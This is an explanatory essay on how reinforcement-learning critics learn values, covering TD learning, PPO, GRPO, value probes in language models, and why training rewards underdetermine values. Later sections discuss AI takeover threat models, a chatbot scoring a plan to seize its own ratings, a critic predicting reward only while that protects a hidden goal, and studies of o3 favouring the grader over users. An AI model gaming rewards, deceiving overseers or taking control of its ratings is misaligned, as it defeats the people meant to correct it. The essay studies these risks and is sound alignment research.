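# What a learned critic comes to value, and how to predict it

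## What a critic is and how reward trains it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. The system acts without being shown the right action, and the training process returns a number, called the reward, for what just happened. The reward might be +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing one, or a person's rating of a chatbot's answer. Over many attempts, the system's behaviour shifts towards what has brought in more reward. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players of backgammon and Go, and AI companies now use the method to help train chatbots.

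Many systems trained by reward contain a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come. Critics are useful because reward tends to arrive late. A chess program may get its +1 at move sixty, but it still has to choose a move at move ten. The critic scores the positions that each move could lead to, and the program then favors moves that lead to high scores. We can therefore start to learn what such a system has come to value by looking at what its critic scores highly. The designers have their own ranking of outcomes, their intended values, but training conveys that ranking only through the rewards.

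### From reward to value

Call the rewards that follow a situation r1, r2, r3 and so on. Their total is the return. Most systems count later rewards for less, by means of a discount rate γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

return = r1 + γr2 + γ²r3 + ...

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 10 if it comes at the next step, 9 if it comes one step later, and 8.1 one step after that. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Discounting can also keep the total finite when a system runs forever. If the system collects a reward of 1 at every step, the undiscounted total is infinite, but the discounted total at γ = 0.9 is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

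The future is uncertain, so the quantity of interest is an average. The value function V gives, for each situation s, the return to expect from there:

V(s) = E[r1 + γr2 + γ²r3 + ...]

E stands for the average over everything that might happen next, weighted by probability. What happens next depends partly on the system's own actions, so a value function is always specific to one way of acting. For example, the same chess position has a higher value for a strong player than for a weak one.

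Nobody can write down the value function for any interesting environment, so a trained component, the critic, estimates it.

### How the estimates improve

One way to train a critic is to let the game finish, then move its estimate for each position towards the sum of discounted rewards that followed that position. Methods that do this are called Monte Carlo methods. They work, but the critic learns nothing until the game ends.

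The alternative uses the fact that the return, r1 + γr2 + γ²r3 + ..., can be written as r1 + γ(r2 + γr3 + ...), where the bracket is the return from the next situation. The true value function therefore satisfies the Bellman equation, V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], where r is the next reward and s′ is the next situation. If the critic's estimates for two successive situations persistently violate this equation, at least one of them is wrong, and training can start to correct it without knowing how the episode ends.

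Temporal-difference learning does exactly that. After each step it adjusts the estimate for the situation just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The bracketed term is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. The step size α sets how much of the gap to close. In the 1988 paper that set out the general method, Richard Sutton traced its earliest use to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program. The program used the difference between its evaluations of two successive positions to correct the earlier evaluation.

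*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, illustrates the rule with a drive home. A driver leaves the office expecting a journey of 30 minutes. Five minutes later, the driver reaches the car, sees that it is raining, and now expects the journey to take 40 minutes in all. It takes 43. A learner that waits for the outcome can correct the estimate made at the office only on arrival, when it moves the estimate towards 43. A temporal-difference learner moves it towards 40 as soon as the driver reaches the car. This second correction uses one guess to improve another, which helps because the later guess takes the rain into account.

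In a smaller example, a system passes through states A, B and C in order, and then the episode ends. It gets no reward on leaving A or B, and a reward of 10 on leaving C. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 10 for C, 0.9 × 10 = 9 for B, and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for A. The critic starts with an estimate of 0 for every state, and the step size is 0.5.

On the first pass, the moves from A to B and from B to C bring no reward and lead to states with estimates of 0, so the estimates for A and B stay at 0. Leaving C brings the reward of 10, and C's estimate moves halfway there, to 5. On the second pass, A's estimate stays at 0 because B's is still 0 when A is updated. B's estimate rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 5) = 2.25 because C's is now 5. C's estimate then moves halfway from 5 to 10, reaching 7.5. A's estimate first becomes positive on the third pass.

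| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 pass | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After 2 passes | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After 3 passes | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| After 10 passes | 7.66 | 8.90 | 9.99 |
| True value | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

Value spreads backwards from the reward, one state per pass.

This critic is a table with three entries. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and no program will ever visit more than a tiny fraction of them, so real critics are usually neural networks. The update rule is the same, except that training adjusts the network's weights in the direction that would shrink the error for the current situation, instead of overwriting a single entry. The network uses the same weights to score every other situation, so a reward in one situation also changes the scores of others. Even situations the system has never been in get a score, whereas a table would have no useful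 entry for them.

### Means as well as ends

In the three-state chain, the rewards are 0, 0 and 10, and the values are 8.1, 9 and 10. State A gives no reward, but a well-trained critic scores it almost as highly as the rewarded state because A leads there.

A state can also have high reward and low value, such as a video game tile that gives the player three points and then drops them into a pit. A critic estimates value, so a good one shouldn't give the same numbers as the reward function. The right test is whether its estimates satisfy the Bellman equation for the given rewards and policy.

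This makes it harder to tell what a system ultimately cares about. The critic gives each situation a single score, which doesn't show whether the situation is good in itself or good for what it leads to. The score for a means also persists for a while after the end is gone. Suppose the designers remove the reward of 10 after the tenth pass. On the eleventh pass, the estimate for C drops to about 5.0, but the estimate for B rises from 8.90 to 8.95 and the estimate for A from 7.66 to 7.84, because each is still moving toward the old estimate of its successor. Further passes would bring all three down to 0, but if training stopped after the eleventh pass, the critic would keep scoring A highly because of a reward that no longer exists.

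How much of this matters depends on how far ahead the system looks. A system that looks only one step ahead needs a critic that has stored the value of every useful intermediate situation. If the system instead imagines a plan through to its end, the critic can score the end directly, and the stored values of A and B matter much less. Most designs of interest fall between these two.

### Actor, world model, critic

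Looking ahead also requires an actor, which proposes actions or plans, and a world model, which predicts what would follow from them. The critic scores the predicted outcome, and if the score is poor, the actor proposes something else. MuZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind that plays chess, Go and video games, learns all three from experience.

A party puzzle illustrates the roles of the actor, the world model and the critic. The task is to cut a hole in a sheet of paper large enough for a person to climb through. Someone new to the puzzle has no habit to rely on, so they think of a cut, picture how the paper would open up, see that the hole is too small, and think of another cut. The actor proposes the cut, the world model predicts how the paper would open, and the critic judges the hole too small. In people these are surely not three cleanly separated modules, and they may overlap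 in an artificial system too.

The division is useful mainly because it shows where to look for a system's preferences. *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 0. Overview and Foundations* opens a series by the researcher Simon Skade on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. According to the essay, an AI able to solve novel problems would need something like this loop, whether or not its builders gave it separate parts. That claim about future systems could turn out false, but in systems that do have the parts, the roles are fairly clear. The world model predicts what will happen, and training corrects it against what did happen. Preferences between outcomes enter through the critic. The critic's scores also train the actor. When an action turns out better than the critic had estimated, training makes that action more likely, so the actor gradually comes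 to favour what the critic rates well.

### Trained to predict reward, without trying to

Training pushes the critic towards better predictions of reward. This doesn't imply that the critic is *trying* to predict reward the way a professional forecaster would, using every relevant fact the system has. Skade has a good example of why it doesn't.

Skade knows that heroin would produce a large reward in the brain, but has never taken it and doesn't crave it. This is because the brain's critic, the part that scores plans, is a fairly crude estimator that doesn't use what the rest of the brain knows in the abstract. It would learn to score the plan of taking heroin highly only after the drug had produced the reward. If the critic used all of the brain's knowledge to forecast reward, finding out that heroin exists would be enough to make anyone an addict.

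In the update rule, r is a reward that has actually arrived. The world model's prediction that some action would bring reward is not an r, so it doesn't by itself change the critic's weights.

The example is imperfect. Most people who know that heroin feels good also know that it ruins lives, which would be reason enough not to want it. The account of the brain behind the example is also only one theory, not settled neuroscience. And people do want some things before they have tried them. A child who has liked nine flavours of ice cream will want the tenth. This case fits the picture quite well, though, because the tenth flavour shares most of its features with situations that have already led to reward, and a critic that has learned to score those features will also score them in new situations. But the critic can't score a feature highly if nothing in its history has given that feature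 a weight, however confidently the world model predicts the consequences.

Designers can narrow the gap by training the critic partly on imagined episodes, as some systems do, with predicted rewards in place of real ones. A fact that only the world model has learned can then affect the critic's estimates before the system encounters it in a real episode. A large enough critic might also compute something very close to a forecast of reward, because that fits the data. So "the critic values reward" is one hypothesis about what training produces, and it needs an argument to support it.

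### A chatbot with a critic

Skade's *[Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* (January 2026) describes an imaginary chatbot that makes these questions concrete. The chatbot is deliberately simple, and Skade doesn't offer it as a good way to build a safe system.

The designers first train an actor and a world model on records of conversations between people and earlier chatbots. The actor predicts what the AI might say next, and the world model predicts what the user might say in reply. Then the designers add a critic, which starts with no training on human text and learns only from human ratings. For each message the actor drafts, the world model predicts the user's likely response, and the critic scores the result. The AI sends the message if the score is high; otherwise, the actor looks for a better one. A human reads each message sent and gives a reward based on whether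 it seems harmless, helpful and honest. Meanwhile, the world model keeps learning to predict replies, and the actor keeps learning from the critic's scores.

The critic receives both the predicted reply and the world model's internal state as the prediction forms. That state consists of long lists of numbers that no human can read directly. To predict a reply well, the world model may have to represent many things, such as whether the draft is accurate or what the user will believe after reading it. The critic can use all of this information, and whether it ends up scoring honesty or something that only looks like honesty to the human depends on which parts it comes to rely on.

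The lesson about means and ends also applies to the chatbot. Suppose the user asks something ambiguous, the discount rate is again 0.9, and replies get the following invented ratings. A clarifying question irritates people slightly and is rated 2, but it leads to an answer rated 9, for a return of 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1. A confident guess is rated 5 and the correction that follows is rated 4, for a return of 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 8.6. A critic that predicts the whole conversation's ratings will assign a higher value to the clarifying question, even though its own rating is the lowest of the four.

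Current language models have no separate actor, world model and critic when they answer a question, although some training methods use a critic and then discard it. Unlike the imaginary chatbot's critic, they learn first from an enormous amount of human writing, and their goal-directed reasoning starts out as an extension of the human reasoning in that text. Skade thinks this start probably accounts for a significant part of why current models are mostly nice, but is unsure how long the effect will last as companies add more reinforcement learning.

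That limitation matters because it leaves out what may be the best reason to expect decent behaviour from the systems people use now, so a pessimistic conclusion about the chatbot applies less strongly to them. But the example has one identifiable component that ranks outcomes, and the signal that trained it is known. In a present-day language model, it is hard even to say which part of the network to examine.

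### Why anyone needs to predict what a critic values

For everyday purposes, it is easier to look at how the chatbot behaves. The training distribution is the range of situations that occur in training and how often each occurs. Within that range, the designers can read the chatbot's answers and correct what they don't like. If the critic has learned something odd that never shows up in those answers, it does no harm within that range.

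Problems arise in situations outside the training range, especially those where a failure would be catastrophic. Skade has in mind an AI capable enough to take over the world, and calls the shift from training situations to ones where the AI has that option the distributional leap. Nobody can safely test the system across that leap, because a real test would have to give it a real opportunity to take over. If it failed the test, there might be nobody left who could fix the critic and try again.

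Designers can and should stage opportunities for a system to take over the world, with nothing real at stake. But a system capable of taking over may well be able to tell a staged opportunity from a genuine one, in which case its good behaviour in the test is evidence only of how it behaves in tests. Perhaps the transition to genuine opportunities will be gradual, with plenty of minor failures to learn from along the way. Even then, somebody has to judge whether those lessons still hold at the next step up, and that judgement is a prediction about what the critic will score highly in situations it hasn't encountered.

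Other engineers face a version of this problem. Nuclear engineers don't melt down a working reactor to test its containment, but they have well-tested theories of how steel and concrete behave under loads the building has never borne. No comparable theory exists for critics. The most direct substitute would be to inspect the network's internals to find out what it values, but Skade thinks researchers are very far from being able to do this and doesn't expect them to manage it in time.

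The remaining approach is to infer from the training process what critic it is likely to produce. For the chatbot, this includes predicting the score its critic would give to a plan that ends with the chatbot in control of its own ratings. The critic will return some number for that plan, although no human has ever rated such a plan.

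## Whether the critic's values decide what the system does

The imaginary chatbot sends a message only if its critic scores the message highly, so predicting the critic's scores is almost the same as predicting the chatbot's behaviour. Most systems don't work like that. Some use a critic only during training, and some never have one. A forecaster should find out what the critic's scores are used for before studying what the critic has learned.

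### When the critic scores plans

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is a clean example. For any position, one neural network produces two outputs. The actor's output is a probability for each legal move, which amounts to a guess about which moves deserve attention. The critic's output is a number between −1 and 1, an estimate of how the game will end. AlphaZero then searches ahead. At each position in the search it follows the move with the highest

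Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average of the critic's scores for the positions the search reached after that move, or 0 if the search hasn't tried the move. P is the actor's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves with a high P and shrinks as the search tries them. When the search ends, the program plays the move it tried most often.

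Suppose there are three moves and c = 1, with invented numbers throughout. The actor gives A a probability of 0.8, B 0.199 and C 0.001. The critic scores every position after A at 0.1, after B at 0.6 and after C at 0.9. The first five tries go to A because of its high probability, and the next twelve go to B. After 800 tries, A has had about 44 and B the rest, so the program plays B, although the actor gave A a higher probability. The search never tries C, which the critic would have scored highest.

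Skade holds that the actor mostly adds efficiency, so the outcomes a system's critic scores highly show where the system is steering. That is right about B, which a better actor would only have found sooner. Training does produce a better actor, by moving the actor's probabilities towards the search's own visit counts. But Skade's view is wrong about C, because even complete knowledge of the critic doesn't let us predict what happens to a plan that is never proposed. AlphaZero's designers add random noise to the actor's probabilities during training so that moves like C are occasionally tried.

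MuZero runs much the same search inside a learned world model. The forecast can therefore also fail if the model wrongly predicts the outcomes that the critic scores.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks people decide in roughly this way too. Suppose someone considers picking the lock on a cabinet to get the candy inside. The world model predicts whether the lock will open, so the critic needs no information about locks. Eating candy in the past has trained the critic to raise the score of any thought that contains eating candy, and a plan that will probably fail contains that idea only faintly. On this account, the critic can be very simple and still determine what the person does.

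A simple critic might also end up deferring to the world model. If the world model predicts how well each plan serves "my goals", and that prediction tracks reward better than the critic's own crude features, training will push the critic towards copying it. The goals that guide the system would then be beliefs in the world model. Byrnes doubts that this could happen to any great extent in a brain, because the critic never stops learning. Once plans that serve the supposed goals stop bringing reward, the critic stops giving them high scores. This argument is reasonable for brains, but weaker for an AI system whose designers freeze its weights before release, or one that could do its damage with a single unusual plan.

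A scorer can also choose among a language model's outputs as it writes. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, had models write four candidates for each step of a solution, keep the one that scored highest, and continue from it. The scorer was a small network that read the model's internal activations and predicted how much the latest paragraph had raised or lowered the chance of a correct answer. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, three models averaged 72.3% with the scorer and 66.1% when they kept a candidate at random. A different scorer would have produced different solutions from the same language model, but only ones the model was already likely to write.

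### When the critic only helps to train the actor

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017, uses a critic during training. The finished system is the actor alone.

Write π(a|s) for the probability that the actor takes action a in situation s, and G for the return that followed. The simplest version of the method moves the actor's weights, on each attempt, by an amount proportional to

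G × ∇ log π(a|s)

where ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which the weights must move to make action a more likely. Actions with large returns get large pushes, and on average the pushes raise the expected return. The trouble is noise. If every return lies between 8 and 10, every action the actor happens to try gets a strong push, and the small differences that matter emerge only after many attempts.

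The remedy is to subtract a baseline b(s), a number that depends on the situation but not on the action, and to push by (G − b(s)) × ∇ log π(a|s) instead. This changes the average push by b(s) times the average of ∇ log π(a|s), and that average is zero:

Σ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) = ∇ Σ π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because ∇ log π is ∇π divided by π. The last step holds because the action probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are.

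For example, suppose an actor has a single weight and currently chooses A and B equally often. A brings a reward of 10 and B a reward of 8. If the actor uses the standard sigmoid function to turn its weight into the probability of choosing A, ∇ log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

| Baseline | Push after A | Push after B | Average push | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −4 | 0.5 | 20.25 |
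| 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20 | −5 | 6 | 0.5 | 30.25 |

The critic supplies the baseline. A good critic would score this situation at 9, and the noise would vanish. A critic that had wrongly learned to score it at 20 would make training noisier than having no critic, but the average push would stay at 0.5, so the actor wouldn't learn the critic's error. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) also notes that even a bad value estimate can be useful as a baseline, because the gradient stays unbiased.

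In practice PPO often gives the critic a larger role. It replaces G − b(s) with a weighted sum of temporal-difference errors,

δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + ...

where δ₀ is the error at the current step, δ₁ the error at the next, and λ (lambda) is a setting between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the critic's scores for all the later situations cancel, and what remains is the return minus the baseline. At λ = 0 only δ₀ survives, so the critic's score for the next situation stands in for the whole future. That score depends on which action the actor took, and so the critic's mistakes can now reach the actor.

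Suppose the critic overrates the next situation by e. This adds γe to δ₀ and subtracts e from δ₁, which has a weight of γλ, so the credit for the current action is too high by γ(1 − λ)e. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, that is 5% of the mistake. But if the critic overrates each of the next T situations by e, the credit is too high by (1 − λ^T)e, again with γ = 1. A language model takes one step per token, which is a word or a piece of one. If its critic overrates flattery for the next hundred tokens, more than 99% of the mistake goes into the credit for starting to flatter.

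Further training gradually reduces such mistakes, because real ratings keep arriving. The actor also receives scores only for situations that came up in training, so it never receives the score a PPO critic would give to seizing control of the ratings. The actor's behaviour in that situation depends on how the actor itself generalizes, which may differ from how the critic does. In the video game CoinRun, researchers found that an actor and a critic from the same training run had learned different goals.

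Other training methods tie the actor much more tightly to the critic. Some pass the critic's gradient straight to the actor, so that the actor's weights move in whatever direction raises the critic's score. Pfau and Vinyals warn that an actor optimized against a wrong value function may never explore enough for the critic to recover. They also describe an extreme case in which the environment shows either a real image or one the actor has made, and gives a reward of 1 for a real one. The actor can't change the reward, but the critic still learns which image features go with reward, and the actor learns to produce them. With methods like these, a forecaster who knows what the critic scores highly knows a good deal about the actor, even if the critic is discarded before anyone uses the system.

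### When there is no critic

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses the average reward of a group of answers as its baseline instead of a critic's estimate. For each question, the model writes several answers. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every token of a correct answer then gets a weight of about 1.73, and every token of a wrong one gets about −0.58. A critic for a large language model is usually another network of about the same size, so omitting it saves a lot of memory. However, a useful step and a pointless one in the same answer receive equal credit.

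Both methods have recent users. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO in January 2025 and was still using it for V3.2 that December. The Open-Reasoner-Zero project (2025) used PPO with λ = 1, which makes the critic only a baseline. Researchers at ByteDance published a critic-free method, DAPO, in March 2025 and one with a critic, VAPO, a month later, and reported better mathematics scores for VAPO. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell which method their current models use. Models trained with any of these published methods write their answers without using a critic, unless someone attaches a scorer afterwards.

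GRPO does not train a critic to predict reward, so a model trained with it has no critic whose values we could examine. The rewards still shape the network, but Alex Turner has argued that they can do so without becoming its goal.

### Value estimates inside language models

A network may learn something like a value function without being trained to. Xu and colleagues looked for one by training a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activations whether the model would answer correctly. They then kept only the most useful 1% or fewer of the probe's inputs, which they call value neurons, and the predictions stayed accurate.

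They found such neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta tuned with a method that needs no critic, and in models from the SimpleRL-Zoo family, which were trained with GRPO. They also compared a SimpleRL-Zoo model with a PPO-trained model that started from the same base model. The two models' value neurons overlapped in position more than expected by chance. One likely explanation is that the estimates come mostly from earlier training on text and very little from any critic.

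The predictions were only modestly accurate, though. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guesswork. Before the model had written anything, value neurons averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone averaged 0.62, and for the smallest model it beat the neurons on both benchmarks. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) had earlier reported a similar signal, using probes that beat chance on trivia before the first word of the answer but did worse on mathematics.

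Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives good reason to think that many of the probes only detect hard questions. A predictor based only on how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded, without the answer's text, scored 0.873 on 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1. Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that reads the opening of an answer. After four tokens, it scored 0.849 in comparisons across different problems but 0.496, about chance level, in comparisons among attempts at the same problem.

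This doesn't rule out an internal value estimate. At the start of an answer, the value is the model's chance of solving the problem, so a probe that measures difficulty there measures the right quantity. But a critic should also register whether the attempt is going well. In a test on two small models, Bulut added fifteen signals from early in the answer to a predictor that used only the question. Its score rose from 0.83 to 0.85, a gain that could easily be due to chance. A signal may still exist later in an answer or in larger models. Xu and colleagues report scores mostly above 0.8 at the end of an answer, but a comparison across problems can't distinguish a good attempt from an easy question.

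It is also unclear whether models use these estimates. When Xu and colleagues set the value neurons in a single layer to zero, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tried. Zeroing random neurons left it at 74.6%. They also tested factual recall in one of those layers, and it changed by less than four points. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations, and disabling those could damage the model generally. Small damage also has more chances to ruin the answer in a long solution than in a short factual reply.

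Even a clean result would not show that a value estimate decides what the model does. A student can know that an exam is going badly without that knowledge determining what the student wants. To show that the estimate acts as a critic, an experimenter would have to raise it for one course of action and see the model switch to that action. An intervention that only breaks the model's ability to do mathematics is much weaker evidence.

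Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect something critic-like in the actor, though they offer it as motivation, not proof. In an idealized form of reinforcement learning that also rewards varied behaviour, the best actor satisfies log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, Q here is the value of taking that action, V is the value of the situation and τ is a constant. The actor's probabilities therefore encode how much better one action is than another in the same situation, but they don't reveal V, so they can't be used to rank situations.

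### Where the preferences sit

Seth Herd, who has worked on computational models of the brain's dopamine system, proposes in *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023) that human values are largely a critic's outputs, estimates of discounted future reward much like those in reinforcement learning. The best evidence comes from animals in simple tasks. When a light repeatedly comes on three seconds before a hungry mouse gets food, the mouse's dopamine response gradually moves from the food to the light. Herd extends this to abstract ideas, so that a person who values freedom has a critic that responds to the concept of freedom, but acknowledges that nobody has direct data on this.

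One commenter doubted that such an open-ended critic could work, because it could reward itself just by imagining good things. Herd answered that real rewards outweigh imagined ones. Someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about fresh meat is very hungry by evening, and the critic learns from that.

If the proposal is right, the designers of a similar AI would have a convenient way to shape its values. They could get it to think about human flourishing and then strengthen every connection from the active concepts to the critic. They would still have to decide what they wanted and check that the system was thinking of the right thing, and Herd worries that the values might shift later.

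Another commenter objected that their reward circuitry would respond strongly to heroin, yet they don't want it. On this view, the avoidance is in the actor and comes from the individual's history, so studying the reward circuitry alone would not reveal it. Herd replied that the critic causes the refusal by giving a terrible score to the life of an addict. The critic also trained the habits that run without its input.

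Actors can hold preferences of their own. In PPO, for example, deleting the critic after training leaves the system's behaviour unchanged. The heroin example supports this point less well. The circuitry that would respond to heroin produces the reward, and in Skade's version of the example, the critic doesn't give a high score to an untried drug. The critic therefore agrees with the behaviour, so the example contains no preference that only the actor could hold.

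The effect of adjusting the critic's scores, as proposed, depends on the system's design. In a system that plans with its critic, raising the score for human flourishing would change decisions immediately, although any further training would move the score back towards what the rewards support. Skade is right that aligning such a system is centrally a matter of getting the critic to score the right outcomes highly. In PPO with λ = 1, raising the same score during training would add noise to the actor's updates but would not change them on average. PPO's critic is discarded after training, and GRPO never uses one. In models trained by either method, the rewards build any ranking of outcomes into the actor, so the forecaster has to work out which rankings the rewards allowed.

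## Which value functions fit the same rewards

Even if a critic predicts every training reward perfectly, those rewards don't determine what it values. A critic with two inputs is enough to show why.

### Two features that never separate

Suppose the imaginary chatbot's critic receives two facts about each draft message: whether the message is true (x₁ is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't) and whether the rater will believe it (x₂, coded the same way). The critic is linear, so it computes

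score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂. To keep the arithmetic simple, γ is 0, so the critic has to predict only the next rating. All the training questions are easy. The raters believe every true message and rate it 10, and they disbelieve every false one and rate it 0. The critic then makes no errors as long as w₁ + w₂ = 10.

After training, someone asks a question on which the raters are mistaken, and the two features separate for the first time.

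| Weights (w₁, w₂) | True and believed | False and disbelieved | True but disbelieved | False but believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| (25, −15) | 10 | 0 | 25 | −15 |

With weights of (10, 0), the critic scores the true answer above the popular falsehood. With (0, 10) it scores the falsehood higher, and with (5, 5) it scores them equally. With (25, −15) it scores an unpopular truth much higher than a truth people accept, and no training question would reveal this.

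More training on easy questions wouldn't help. Each update moves a weight by the step size times the error times the feature. The two features are equal on every easy question, so both weights move by the same amount, and training corrects their sum without changing their difference. A critic that starts at (0, 0) ends at (5, 5), while one that starts at (3, −1) ends at (7, 3). The value a critic gives the hard question therefore depends partly on its initial weights.

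Larger critics have the same problem. If a function fits every training situation, we can add to it any function that is zero in those situations, and the sum will fit just as well but can return any score elsewhere. Infinitely many functions therefore fit the training situations, but their number alone doesn't imply that a network is likely to learn a bad one.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, describes a real case, though it concerns an actor's behaviour and not a critic's scores. Researchers trained a small network to find cheese in virtual mazes, and the cheese was always somewhere in the top right. At least three goals fit that training:

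- get the cheese
- go to the top-right corner, then get the cheese
- get the cheese if it is in the top right, and otherwise avoid it

When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went straight past it to the corner. Watching the network in the training mazes could not have revealed this.

Temporal-difference training can also leave a critic's values unsettled even for situations in the data, because the training target includes the critic's own estimate for the next situation. Suppose the data contain a move from A to B with no reward, and nothing about what follows B. With γ = 0.9, the Bellman equation requires only that V(A) = 0.9 × V(B). V(A) = 9 and V(B) = 10 satisfy it, but so do V(A) = 90 and V(B) = 100.

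*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that with finite data, infinitely many wrong value functions can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly. It also shows that the size of a critic's Bellman errors is only weakly related to how far its estimates are from the true values. If every estimate is too high by 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, the mistakes on the two sides of the equation mostly cancel, leaving an error of 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. The equation is therefore a reliable test of a critic only when the data also cover what happens next. The chatbot's designers can avoid much of this problem by following each conversation to its end, but that doesn't help separate truth from belief.

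### Scorers that learned from the same data

Reward models give some idea of how much real scorers differ. A reward model is a network that learns to score answers by training on people's choices between pairs of them. Companies then use its scores as the reward when they train a chatbot. A reward model scores the answer it is given, whereas a critic estimates the reward still to come.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models independently on the same preferences, starting from the same underlying network. On each of four test sets, the ten scores for a single answer had an average variance above 4. The paper found that constant offsets between the models couldn't alone explain this disagreement. Such offsets would be harmless, because choices between pairs fix only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to all of one model's scores, for example,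 changes none of its preferences.

The same data can also support a narrow lesson and a broad one. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers to requests for advice on subjects such as medicine, finance and home safety, with the harmful answer marked as preferred. "Prefer harmful advice on these subjects" and "prefer harm" fit these pairs equally well. The models learned the broad lesson and preferred harmful answers to general questions too. A control model that learned a benign preference about politeness did not prefer harmful answers to those questions.

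More varied data rule out more functions, but the data have to resemble the situations that matter. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compares reward models trained on several public collections of preferences, using the same test for all of them. Models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF learned to separate good answers from bad by fairly large margins, but they did worse than models trained on SHP, whose comparisons had more in common with the test. Models trained on UltraFeedback, which supplied the test questions, did best because its margins were much larger than SHP's. Designers who worry about a chatbot taking control of its own ratings have no collection of preferences that resembles that situation.

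### Seven candidates for the chatbot

Each of these candidates for the chatbot's critic would predict the ratings fairly well in ordinary conversations.

| Candidate | What the critic computes | Why it fits the ratings | Where it departs from the intended values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty or helpfulness itself | Whether the message matches the world model's own beliefs, or gives users what they would want if they knew the consequences | Raters mark down the falsehoods and bad advice they notice | Nowhere, if the concept is exactly the designers' own; a looser one might permit true but misleading statements |
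| The rater's belief or approval | Whether the rater will think the message true, or will like it | Raters rate what they think of the message | Wherever raters are mistaken or open to manipulation |
| The reward signal itself | The number that the training process will record | Training corrects the critic towards exactly this number | Wherever the system can change the number without pleasing anyone |
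| Surface features | Praise words in the predicted reply, a confident tone, length, neat formatting | Good answers often have these features | Confident nonsense, or warm thanks from a user who now believes something false |
| Useful means valued as ends | Signs of progress, such as a clarifying question or a user's trust | They tend to come before high ratings | Wherever the system can collect the means forever and never reach the end |
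| A mixture of patterns with no short description | Many small rules, each roughly right in some cases | The rules make up for one another's errors in training | Hard to say in advance, since none of the rules had to work outside training |
| Accurate reward prediction that serves another goal | A correct forecast of reward, for as long as being correct protects the other goal | A correct forecast leaves training nothing to change | When the system can act on the other goal safely |

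A critic that values the rater's approval and one that values the recorded reward agree as long as the record matches the rater's approval. Suppose the chatbot finds a way to enter its own ratings into the database. The critic that values the recorded reward would score this plan highly, but the one that values approval would score it badly, at least if the raters would find out.

There is evidence that training can make a language model more sensitive to what it thinks earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a particular coding style while another authority, such as the user, wants the opposite style. The other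 copy's documents swap the two preferences. If each copy then tends toward the style the grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader over the other authority. The difference between the copies tended to grow over the run, but it stayed close to zero when the documents described conflicts between authorities other than the grader.

In one test, the model also had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. The late version's honesty there depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did.

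This is good evidence that reward-seeking is more than a theoretical worry. However, Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, so we can't tell from their results which of these candidates training produced. The results also come from the behaviour of whole models, not from a critic's scores.

There is clearer evidence that scorers themselves favor surface features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and language models acting as judges preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and wordy ones 60.1% of the time. Miscalibration, the rate at which their preferences disagreed with people's, was above 50% for vagueness and jargon. The paper traces these biases to quirks in the training data. Further training on examples designed to counter the biases reduced average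 miscalibration by only 6.9%.

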